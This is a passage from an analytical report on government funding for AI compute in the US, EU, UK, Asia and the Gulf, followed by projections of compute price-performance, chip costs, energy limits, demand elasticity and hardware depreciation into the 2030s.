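FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* describes a request for $1.2 billion for several AI supercomputers in fiscal 2027, the closest any request came to buying a large amount of compute. Both chambers of Congress rejected it. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that a Senate draft instead allows about $468 million for all Genesis work at three Energy Department offices, and that the department is running on 2026 funding levels until 11 December. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said that funding limits what it can achieve. AGU (2026) reports that the House committee supports the mission but wants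 more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs.

The full $1.2 billion would have bought about 39,000 H100-equivalents at $31,000 each, the price assumed earlier for 2027. OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The request equals about nine days of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026.

The first new machine, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. It has more than 4,000 AMD chips and a peak speed of 20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). An H100's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵, so Lux equals roughly 10,000 of them. If Lux ran nothing else for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 needed but only a seventh of what Grok 4 needed.

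Lux won't do that, because about half its time goes to Genesis research and the rest to AMD, which helped pay for it (The Vanguard USA, *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, 2026). A second machine, Discovery, should arrive in 2028 as part of the same $1 billion deal. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, expects two more in 2027 and 2028.

A much larger machine is still only planned. In October 2025 Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. Each Blackwell chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 14% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A 100-day run on the whole machine would use 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the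 training compute of Grok 4.

In July 2026, however, Argonne was still asking companies how they might help build and finance a centre of that size. Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. The centre seems to be the same project or its successor, since Nvidia is again the supplier. Investors will want paying customers, so a frontier developer could end up renting part of the centre, although Argonne describes it as a resource for science, engineering and medicine.

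### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission launched InvestAI in 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train very large models (*InvestAI* (2026)). Firm commitments are far smaller. EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner states, sets out the funding arrangements in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

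The tender seeks four medium and three large gigafactories. In the first phase, the EU pays €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one, and national governments must at least match those amounts. The contract legally commits the EU to €1 billion in total. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed.

The winning consortia finance, build and run the sites. The authorities buy computing time from them over five years, starting only once a site works, so none of this money pays for construction directly. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of what a project spends on computing equipment, excluding buildings and electricity. A large site would therefore have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion available over both phases. The tender's indicative cost for developing, deploying and operating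 a whole gigafactory is at least €4–5 billion, so a site near that figure would receive less than the full amount.

The first phase's €2 billion of EU and national money would rent about 26,000 H100s for five years, assuming $1.15 to the euro and $2 per H100-hour. That number of chips equals 1.5% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the second phase goes ahead in full, the total of €10 billion would rent about 130,000. The real numbers would probably be lower, because the authorities are buying managed services and ready-to-use models, which cost more than bare chips.

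The sites will be bigger than their public share. Their minimum sizes add up to 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. A large site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could slightly exceed Grok 4's training compute in 100 days if it did nothing else. But operators only have to make their best efforts to give the authorities a single block of chips for a large training run. If OpenAI's fleet grew 2.5x a year, it would reach 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, and all seven gigafactories together would equal about 2% of that.

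The timetable keeps slipping. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites from November 2026 to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets. The deadline for large sites is now 30 December, with awards due early in 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Consortia then have up to 18 months to open their sites. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for it so they could arrange financing and contracts (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)).

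Potential bidders worry that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* also reports their complaint that the tender requires an equal split between training and using models, when demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for use. But the split applies only to the computing time that public authorities buy, and it is between development platforms and ready-made AI services. The rest of a site's capacity can serve anyone who passes its security screening, including American cloud companies. Renting to those companies would make the sites easier to finance, but Europe would then be subsidising capacity that they might have built anyway.

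### Britain, Asia and the Gulf

Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource, cost £225 million and opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The government plans to expand the Resource 20-fold by 2030, to the equivalent of roughly 110,000 H100s. That would make it about the size of one large European AI gigafactory, and like Isambard it would serve many research groups at once.

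China supports AI computing mainly by making chips and electricity cheaper. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), invests in semiconductor companies. Cities such as Shanghai give start-ups vouchers towards renting compute, and several provinces have cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. At the US costs described earlier, electricity is 7% of a site's yearly cost, so halving the bill would save less than 4%. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work, which offsets part of the saving. The chip fund matters more because export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy.

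India's AI programme, approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion, subsidises the rent on more than 38,000 chips that mostly belong to private companies. South Korea spent 1.46 trillion won (around $1 billion) on about 13,000 chips in 2025 and plans to have about 50,000. Japan promised over 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) for chips and AI up to 2030, but much of it supports chip factories.

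State-linked money comes closest to frontier AI in the Gulf. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was one of the four original shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building a one-gigawatt site that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. If filled with Nvidia GB200 chips, the site would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, twice the minimum for all seven European gigafactories combined. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would also cost more than the whole gigafactory programme.

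| Programme | Announced | Legally committed or spent | Chips or power | In operation | Frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Lux and Discovery | $1 billion, partly from AMD | Lux is built | Lux: about 10,000 H100-equivalents | 2026 and 2028 | No; Lux is too small and serves researchers |
| US: Argonne centre | At least $6 billion of private money | No federal sum announced | 100,000 GPUs | No firm date | Large enough, but meant for science |
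| US: other Genesis work | Over $5 billion | Depends on yearly budgets | Mostly grants, data and facilities | From 2026 | No |
| EU: gigafactories, first phase | €2 billion | €1 billion from the EU, matched by states | At least 220,000 H100-equivalents | By about late 2028 | No |
| EU: gigafactories, second phase | Up to €8 billion | Nothing yet | At least 600,000 in total | About 2029 | One large site could match Grok 4 |
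| UK: Isambard-AI | £225 million | Spent | About 5,400 H100-equivalents | 2025 | No; serves researchers |
| China: third chip fund | 344 billion yuan | Registered capital | Chip production | From 2024 | Indirectly |
| UAE: G42's site for OpenAI | Total cost not announced | Not public | 1 gigawatt | First part due in 2026 | Yes, if OpenAI uses it for training |
| India: AI programme | $1.2 billion | Approved by the cabinet | Over 38,000 chips | From 2025 | No; many small users |
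| South Korea: state purchases | About 50,000 chips | 1.46 trillion won in 2025 | About 13,000 chips bought in 2025 | From 2025 | No; domestic models |

The table can't be added up to a world total because some rows mix public and private money and others count chip factories. Even inside the EU, nobody has a reliable figure, because AI rarely has its own budget line and EU programmes don't label it consistently, as EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* explains.

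### Which money adds to frontier training

Machines that governments own outright add compute for science but almost none for frontier training, because hundreds of projects share them. When chips are scarce, public orders also displace private ones. In the United States, private money is replacing public money: AMD paid for part of Lux, and companies have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other support.

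Grants have a similar effect. The Energy Department gave $159 million to 12 Genesis projects in fields such as fusion and geothermal energy (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026). Some of this may only offset cuts elsewhere, since the Trump administration also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, 2026).

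The companies that build frontier capacity also get tax relief, which is probably worth more to them than any of these programmes. A US law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full price of equipment from their taxable profit in the first year, instead of the 20% allowed under the ordinary five-year schedule. With a 21% tax rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers pays $16.8 billion less tax in the first year and $16.8 billion more over the following years. Having the money early is worth about $3 billion if the company needs a 10% return. Hyperscalers would have bought most of those servers anyway, so much of the relief replaces their own money. A company without profits, such as OpenAI, benefits only if the companies it rents computing from pass on some of the saving.

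Government purchases give developers more revenue, which they can spend on training. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million would be less than 0.5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026.

Government loans lower the cost of projects that private lenders find too risky, but they often go to companies that could borrow elsewhere. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a large power company, to restart a nuclear reactor whose electricity Microsoft had already agreed to buy. Constellation could probably have borrowed the money privately at a higher rate. Buying shares in an AI developer adds more directly to frontier training if the developer issues new shares and spends the proceeds on compute. If a public fund buys shares from an existing owner, the developer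 receives no money. If private investors already want more shares than the developer is selling, public money mostly replaces private money.

### The dispute over guarantees

A loan guarantee could finance far more compute per public dollar than any of these, because the government pays only if the borrower defaults. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" to help finance AI chips. After an immediate backlash, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that she had chosen the wrong word.

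David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He made an exception for chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. He also suggested that governments could build and own a reserve of computing power for themselves.

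Rejecting guarantees still left large subsidies possible. A few days earlier, in an October letter to the White House, OpenAI had proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and server makers. On a $38 billion site, such a credit could be worth up to $13 billion. Taxpayers would pay that sum even if the site succeeded, whereas a guarantee would cost them money only if it failed.

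Supporters of guarantees can point out that lenders already require them, as in Anthropic's Big Sky deal, and that a federal guarantor could back far more debt than Broadcom can. US budget law would also make the guarantee look cheap, because Congress has to set aside only the expected loss:

debt guaranteed = money set aside ÷ expected loss rate

If officials expected to lose 10%, Congress would need to set aside $7.2 billion to guarantee $72 billion, Broadcom's maximum exposure from its two Anthropic deals. But the loss could be far larger in a general slump. In the earlier example of Anthropic failing a year after delivery with chip prices halved, Broadcom pays $11.6 billion on $24 billion of remaining senior debt. At that rate, the government would lose about $35 billion on a $72 billion guarantee.

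Sacks's argument works well when a single company fails, because its rivals could take over its chips and customers. It hardly applies to a slump that hits all of them, which is when lenders would most want a public guarantee and when it would cost the government the most. Refusing a guarantee in advance gives lenders a reason to be careful, but only if they believe the government would still refuse in a crisis.

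Europe is more open to public credit. The European Investment Bank, which the EU member states own, has agreed to help finance AI gigafactories, according to Science|Business' *EIB Group and European Commission join forces to finance AI gigafactories*. That support is for sites, but it does not cover the debts of frontier developers.

### What would move the frontier

Public money would need to be at least ten times larger and pay for compute that one developer or project can use in a single block. A one-gigawatt site costs about 30 times as much as the request that Congress rejected. Governments would also have to commit the money for several years, because chipmakers and lenders cannot rely on a programme that needs a new vote every December.

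The fiscal 2027 budget is therefore a poor early indicator of whether public money will substantially raise spending on frontier compute. Even if Congress restored the full $1.2 billion after 11 December, that spending would barely change. Agreement on the next EU budget would release up to €4 billion for gigafactories, spread over several sites and years. Stronger signs would be an appropriation of $20 billion or more for chips, or a multi-year contract that reserved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents for one training project. Argonne's search for partners could lead to a smaller contract of this kind if the federal government agreed to pay for most of the centre's capacity.

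A guarantee could have an effect sooner, because it could enlarge deals that banks and developers already have. The first sign might be a few lines in a spending bill that set aside money for expected losses, or a decision by the Energy Department's loan office to accept AI chips as collateral, neither of which would require the government to buy chips.

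## How much more compute each dollar will buy into the 2030s

As chips improve, the same budget buys more compute. If price-performance keeps rising 1.3x a year, a dollar will buy 10.6 times as much compute in 2035 as in 2026. At 1.5x a year it will buy 38 times as much, and at 1.15x only 3.5 times.

### How quickly compute has become cheaper

The 1.3x figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that leading AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. To include the cost of server hardware, Epoch AI takes the price of an eight-chip server, divides it by eight and adjusts for inflation.

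In August 2026 Epoch AI published a higher estimate, that compute per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate covers the chips customers bought each quarter, weighted by spending, and excludes the cost of servers. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but compute per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

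Part of that jump depends on how compute is measured. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. But Nvidia's GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic and no faster in 8-bit or 16-bit, and its score appears to reflect the 4-bit speed. More than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025 went to GB300s. If GB300s were counted at the GB200's speed, compute per dollar would have grown 31% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, instead of the 40% in Epoch AI's data. For training that doesn't use 4-bit numbers, compute per dollar has therefore grown about as fast as the older estimate suggests.

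In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's data centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled every 5.03 years, which implies that 16-bit compute per dollar grew about 41% a year. The researchers reject the faster "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it mixes 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

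Memory improved much more slowly. Its size and bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data) doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, and bandwidth per dollar rose only about 7% a year. Faster arithmetic therefore helps little when a chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

### Which gains can continue

The gains came from five sources, and two of them have mostly run out:

| Source | Past gain | Can it continue? |
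|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | At most 2.9x from 2017 to 2026 | Yes, but slowly |
| Larger chips and packages | Two large dies in each Blackwell chip | Yes, with little saving per operation |
| Shorter number formats | About 8x from 32 bits to 4 | Hardly |
| Specialised circuits | Roughly 1.2x a year | Mostly a one-time gain |
| Memory and networking | Bandwidth up about 1.23x a year | Yes, but at a rising cost |

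Nvidia's 2017 chips used a 12-nanometre manufacturing process, and its Rubin chips of 2026 use a 3-nanometre one. On a chip of constant size, the smaller transistors made typical AI workloads at most 2.9 times as fast, or 13% faster a year. Under the traditional rule for shrinking transistors, the speedup would have been about 8 times. Each new process also makes a silicon wafer more expensive, so performance per dollar improves by less.

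Chipmakers can also make chips faster by using more silicon. The machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's largest dies (single pieces of silicon) had nearly reached that limit, so Blackwell joins two dies in one package. The faster chip therefore needs twice the silicon. Splitting a design into smaller dies saves some money because a smaller die is less likely to have a defect.

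Shorter number formats gave the easiest gains. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times faster, equivalent to 23% a year over a decade. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room to go below 4 bits. A 2-bit number can take only four values, compared with 16 for a 4-bit number. Some developers can still gain by moving their training from 16 bits to 8 or 4, but only once.

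Specialised circuits also made chips much faster. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step. The first version did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, with the gain from tensor cores counted separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues include that gain and get 62%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.2 for each year of growth.

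AI chips could still be specialised further. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare multiplier needs around 4,800. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the minimum. Removing more of this overhead would make a chip less flexible, which is risky when AI methods change every year.

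Memory and networking matter most for inference. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but performs better at inference because of its memory, according to IFP, a US think tank. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares two Blackwell systems on one large model. In theory the newer GB300 should do 1.25 times as much work per dollar as the GB200, but at its best it did 2.31 times as much, because its larger memory allowed more efficient ways of dividing the model among chips. In another SemiAnalysis test, with both systems using 8-bit numbers, the GB300 achieved up to 65 times the performance of an H100 system. That is a best case for a particular kind of service, and a training run would gain far less.

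### What the current chips cost

Nvidia and its rivals rarely publish prices, so the chip prices below are based on Epoch AI's data and the makers' stated speeds. The exception is Rubin's price, which comes from *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs report (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026).

| Chip | Price | 16-bit speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Performance per dollar, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 in 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
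| Nvidia GB200 | About $37,000 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | About $42,000 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | About $4,000, cost to Google | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About $4,000, cost to Amazon | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | $80,500 with its share of the server | About 4–5 | Not comparable |

Google's and Amazon's chips look far cheaper mainly because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. Lee and Greenbaum put Nvidia's gross margin at roughly 75%. The GB300 would score about 9 in the table, ahead of both rivals' chips, if Nvidia sold it at cost. An outside customer who buys or rents TPUs also pays a margin to Google or Broadcom.

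Competition could therefore make compute cheaper without any technical progress, but the cost of a site would fall by less than the price of its chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a whole site costs about $79,000 per GB200. If Nvidia's margin fell to 50%, the chip's price would halve and the site would cost 23% less. Each dollar would then buy 1.3 times as much compute, a gain equal to one year of normal progress.

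Google's newer TPUs are much faster than the v6e. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Each TPU therefore has the power of about 2.5 H100s, which roughly matches a GB200.

With Rubin, the gain in compute per dollar depends heavily on the number format. A GB200 with its server and networking costs about $50,000 in Epoch AI's model, so Rubin costs 1.6 times as much. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 to 2 times as fast, so a dollar buys at most 25% more compute. At 8 bits, Nvidia announced a speedup of about 3.3x over Blackwell, which would double compute per dollar in roughly two years. Developers who already train in 8-bit arithmetic will see normal or better progress, while those still using 16-bit will see little.

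A GPU generation that improves performance per dollar only slightly would have a precedent. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 offered only about 1.3 times the performance per dollar of the A100 in 2023. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) attributes the small gain to the H100's much higher price.

### Why compute became more expensive in 2026

Memory is the largest component cost of an AI chip. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The late-2025 share could be between 54% and 73% if the estimates for memory and for the other components are off in opposite directions. Logic dies, which do the arithmetic, account for only 13%.

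Spending on this memory grew from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Memory's 63% share of component costs excludes servers, networking, buildings and Nvidia's margin. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, so memory accounted for roughly a sixth of what they paid. If memory prices doubled and Nvidia passed on the increase without a markup, the average chip would cost about 16% more. The percentage increase would be much larger for TPUs and Trainium chips, whose cost to their owners is close to the cost of production.

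Higher component prices raise capex without adding compute. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion capex outlook, or about 13%, to higher component prices, and Meta raised its 2026 capex range by $10 billion partly because of them.

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and chips available without a long contract had sold out. At full theoretical speed, a dollar of H100 rental therefore bought 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in March, down from 2.1 × 10¹⁸ in October. Developers with older long-term contracts kept their lower prices.

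*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because the mix of chips on offer changed. Even so, renters gained little from Blackwell's better price-performance, because the shortage let the chips' owners charge more. High rents move money from developers to cloud companies, so they raise developers' spending on compute without increasing the amount of compute in the world.

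These pressures could ease within a few years, since memory makers have a strong reason to expand production and prices fell after earlier memory shortages. A permanent slowdown would have to come from limits in the technology.

### How far hardware can improve by 2035

Chipmakers' plans are fairly firm until about 2028. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap schedules Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a new design called Feynman for 2028. TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, announced in 2025 that its A14 process would enter production in 2028. A14 should use up to 30% less power than the N2 process of late 2025 at the same speed, and fit about 20% more transistors into the same area. Over about three years, energy efficiency would improve by up to 13% a year and density by about 6% a year. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers, has published a roadmap with a new process about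 every two years until 2036. The roadmap shows what engineers consider possible but doesn't include the cost of each transistor.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, models what happens when transistors stop shrinking at roughly the size of a silicon atom. It projects that current kinds of chips will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The fastest chip in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reached about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which left a possible gain of 1.1x to 11x. The model describes 32-bit speed, but AI chips have since improved mostly through tensor cores, shorter number formats and multiple dies. The projected plateau therefore suggests that gains from smaller transistors will run out, but it doesn't show when AI compute will stop improving.

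Energy sets a more distant limit. Ho and colleagues estimated how many 4-bit operations a conventional chip could ever perform per joule. For the transistors, they used:

operations per joule = 1 / (energy per switch × switches per operation)

A reliable switch loses at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules as heat, and an operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches. This limits efficiency to between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, with a geometric midpoint of 1.9 × 10¹⁶. Wires lower the limit because a chip has to charge them to send a signal, and their capacitance per centimetre hardly changes as transistors shrink. The estimated limit for switches and wires together is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

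At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), chips would reach that limit around 2039. If efficiency doubles only every three years, as the earlier hardware study found for AI chips, they would reach it around 2046. Ho and colleagues aimed for an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. If the limit is ten times lower, chips would reach it between 2032 and 2036, so it could matter within the period.

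Better energy efficiency lowers the cost of compute only modestly. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center, the building and electricity account for about $2.4 billion of the $8.5 billion yearly cost, so halving the power needed for each operation would reduce the cost of compute by around 14% if chip prices stayed the same. Better efficiency would help much more where a developer has money for chips but cannot get more power.

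Ho and colleagues' figures also show why engineers want new designs. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching one bit from memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as the operation itself. Chips reuse each number many times so they can fetch data less often, but moving data still takes much of their energy.

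Optical links, which carry data between chips as light, are the closest to wide use. Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics in 2025, and large clusters will very probably use optical links widely by 2030. These links save power and let more chips work together, but they don't make the arithmetic cheaper. Stacking memory or processors shortens the wires between them, but the layers are hard to cool and a defect in one can ruin the stack, so stacking has perhaps an even chance of becoming standard in leading AI chips by the early 2030s. In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory. Many versions use analogue signals, whose errors are a problem for training, and the technology probably has less than a 10% chance of doing much frontier training by 2035. Reversible logic, which recovers energy that switches normally lose as heat, could exceed the limit that Ho and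 colleagues calculated, but it is even less likely to be used for much frontier training by then.

These prospects suggest slower progress after 2030, when shorter formats will have stopped helping and transistors will be close to their limits. The odds in this table are rough judgements:

| Path | Growth in compute per dollar to 2030 | Growth from 2030 to 2035 | Total gain from 2026 to 2035 | Odds |
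|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.2x a year | 1.1x a year | 3.3x | 25% |
| Middle | 1.3x a year | 1.2x a year | 7.1x | 50% |
| Fast | 1.5x a year | 1.3x a year | 19x | 25% |

The fast path probably requires lower chip margins as well as new designs. The slow path could come about simply because memory stays expensive.

### When cheaper compute raises spending

Cheaper compute can make buyers spend less, since they can do the same work for less money, or more, if it makes new uses worthwhile. Lee and Greenbaum treat this as one of the main uncertainties in AI investment. The earlier formula for spending on automated tasks also applies to compute. If p is now the price of compute, k the size of the market and e the elasticity of demand (the earlier σ, or how strongly use responds to price), then:

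spending = k × p¹⁻ᵉ

When p falls, spending rises only if e exceeds 1. The middle path above makes compute 7.1 times cheaper by 2035:

| Elasticity | Compute used if the price halves | Spending if the price halves | Compute used at 1/7.1 of the price | Spending at 1/7.1 of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6x | 0.81x | 3.9x | 0.56x |
| 1.5 | 2.8x | 1.4x | 19x | 2.7x |

An elasticity of 0.7 would cut spending by 44% over nine years if nothing else changed. At 1.5, spending would grow about 11% a year, far below the 70% annual growth in hyperscalers' capex since 2024. The elasticity would have to be about 3 for hardware that improves 1.3x a year to explain all of that growth. Most of the increase must therefore have come from better models and more customers, which raised demand at any given price (a larger k).

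Evidence on usage is hard to interpret for the same reason. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5 to 10 times a year. If falling prices alone had caused the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, the elasticity would be between 1.5 and 2.0. But an elasticity of 0.7 also fits the 2025 figures if prices fell fivefold and demand at constant prices grew 7.6x. With an elasticity of 1 or more, that demand would have grown 4.7x or less. Growth of 7.6x seems high but isn't impossible for a product that was becoming much more useful.

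OpenAI's revenue rose in 2026 despite its price cuts, and new uses have appeared quickly, which both suggest an elasticity above 1, at least for now. Eassa, writing for Nvidia, cites data showing that programming grew from 11% to about 50% of queries in 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. But better models, rather than lower prices, may explain both trends. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, so many customers were paying for new abilities instead of saving money on old ones.

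The 2026 shortage is clearer evidence that demand itself grew. H100 rents rose 38% in five months, which should have reduced how much compute buyers wanted, yet Anthropic's compute spending grew 4x a year. Price and quantity can rise together like this only if buyers want more compute at every price.

AI prices also fell five- to tenfold a year, and hardware gains of 1.3x a year explain only between a ninth and a sixth of that fall on a logarithmic scale. Better software and competition explain the rest. The elasticity may change too. An office that processes a fixed number of invoices will spend less as the price falls, but a laboratory with a long list of experiments can always run more of them, so spending would respond most strongly to cheaper chips if research agents became a large part of demand.

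### How faster progress shortens a chip's useful life

Better chips also make the installed ones less valuable. If a new chip does 1.3 times as much work per dollar each year, the owner of an old one has to lower its rent by about 23% a year to compete. Most of its income then has to come early. With a required return r, hardware progress of g a year and a first-year payment P, the repayment formula used for $1 trillion of hardware becomes:

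K = P/(1 + r) + P/(g(1 + r)²) + … + P/(gᴸ⁻¹(1 + r)ᴸ)

For a six-year life and a 10% return, the chip has to earn these shares of its purchase price, after operating costs:

| Hardware progress per year | Earnings needed in year 1 | Earnings needed in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% |
| 1.3x | 37% | 10% |
| 1.5x | 46% | 6% |
| 2x | 61% | 2% |

If progress sped up from 1.3x to 1.5x, new hardware would have to earn 22% more in its first year. Prices would also fall faster, so after about 17 months compute would be cheaper than if progress had stayed at 1.3x. A developer that borrows against its chips would face the higher early cost immediately.

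Faster progress also makes waiting more attractive. If compute per dollar grows 1.3x a year, a buyer who waits a year saves about 30% of the price, including a year's interest at 10%. At 1.5x, the buyer saves 39%. But the buyer also gives up a year of income. At the March 2026 rent, an H100's worth of compute in constant use earned about $20,600 a year, or 41% to 66% of the $31,000 to $50,000 it cost to build, so buying at once was usually the better choice. If rents halved, many buyers would do better to wait, and their delay would reduce spending just as supply was catching up.

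How long chips last became a public dispute in November 2025. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the large technology companies of inflating their profits by depreciating servers over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still in heavy use.

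In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The assumed life greatly affects reported profits. If 65% of the roughly $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 goes on servers and networking, the annual expense will be $79 billion if spread over six years, or $158 billion if spread over three. The cash paid is the same either way, but lower profits could make investors and lenders less willing to fund the next purchase.

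Rental prices in 2026 mostly supported the longer useful lives. Lee and Greenbaum conclude that rents for A100s and H100s suggest useful lives of five to six years or more, though they note that the shortage may explain this. Over two years, Sarı's median rent for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. Rents for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 22% a year, almost exactly the rate expected if hardware improves 1.3x a year.

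Burry's argument is stronger for frontier training. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. After that, owners have to find less demanding work for the chip, such as serving smaller models. There has been enough demand for such work so far, but it is not yet clear whether there will be enough for the millions of Blackwell chips that will reach that age around 2029.

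Old chips can stay profitable for a long time because they cost little to run. Electricity for an H100, including cooling, costs about 12 cents an hour, so its rental price could fall by 90% and still cover the power bill. Owners would retire H100s sooner if power were scarce. A gigawatt of GB200s has about 1.7 times the computing power of a gigawatt of H100s, so an owner who can't get more electricity may replace working H100s to free up power for newer chips.

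## How fast chips, data centres and power can be built

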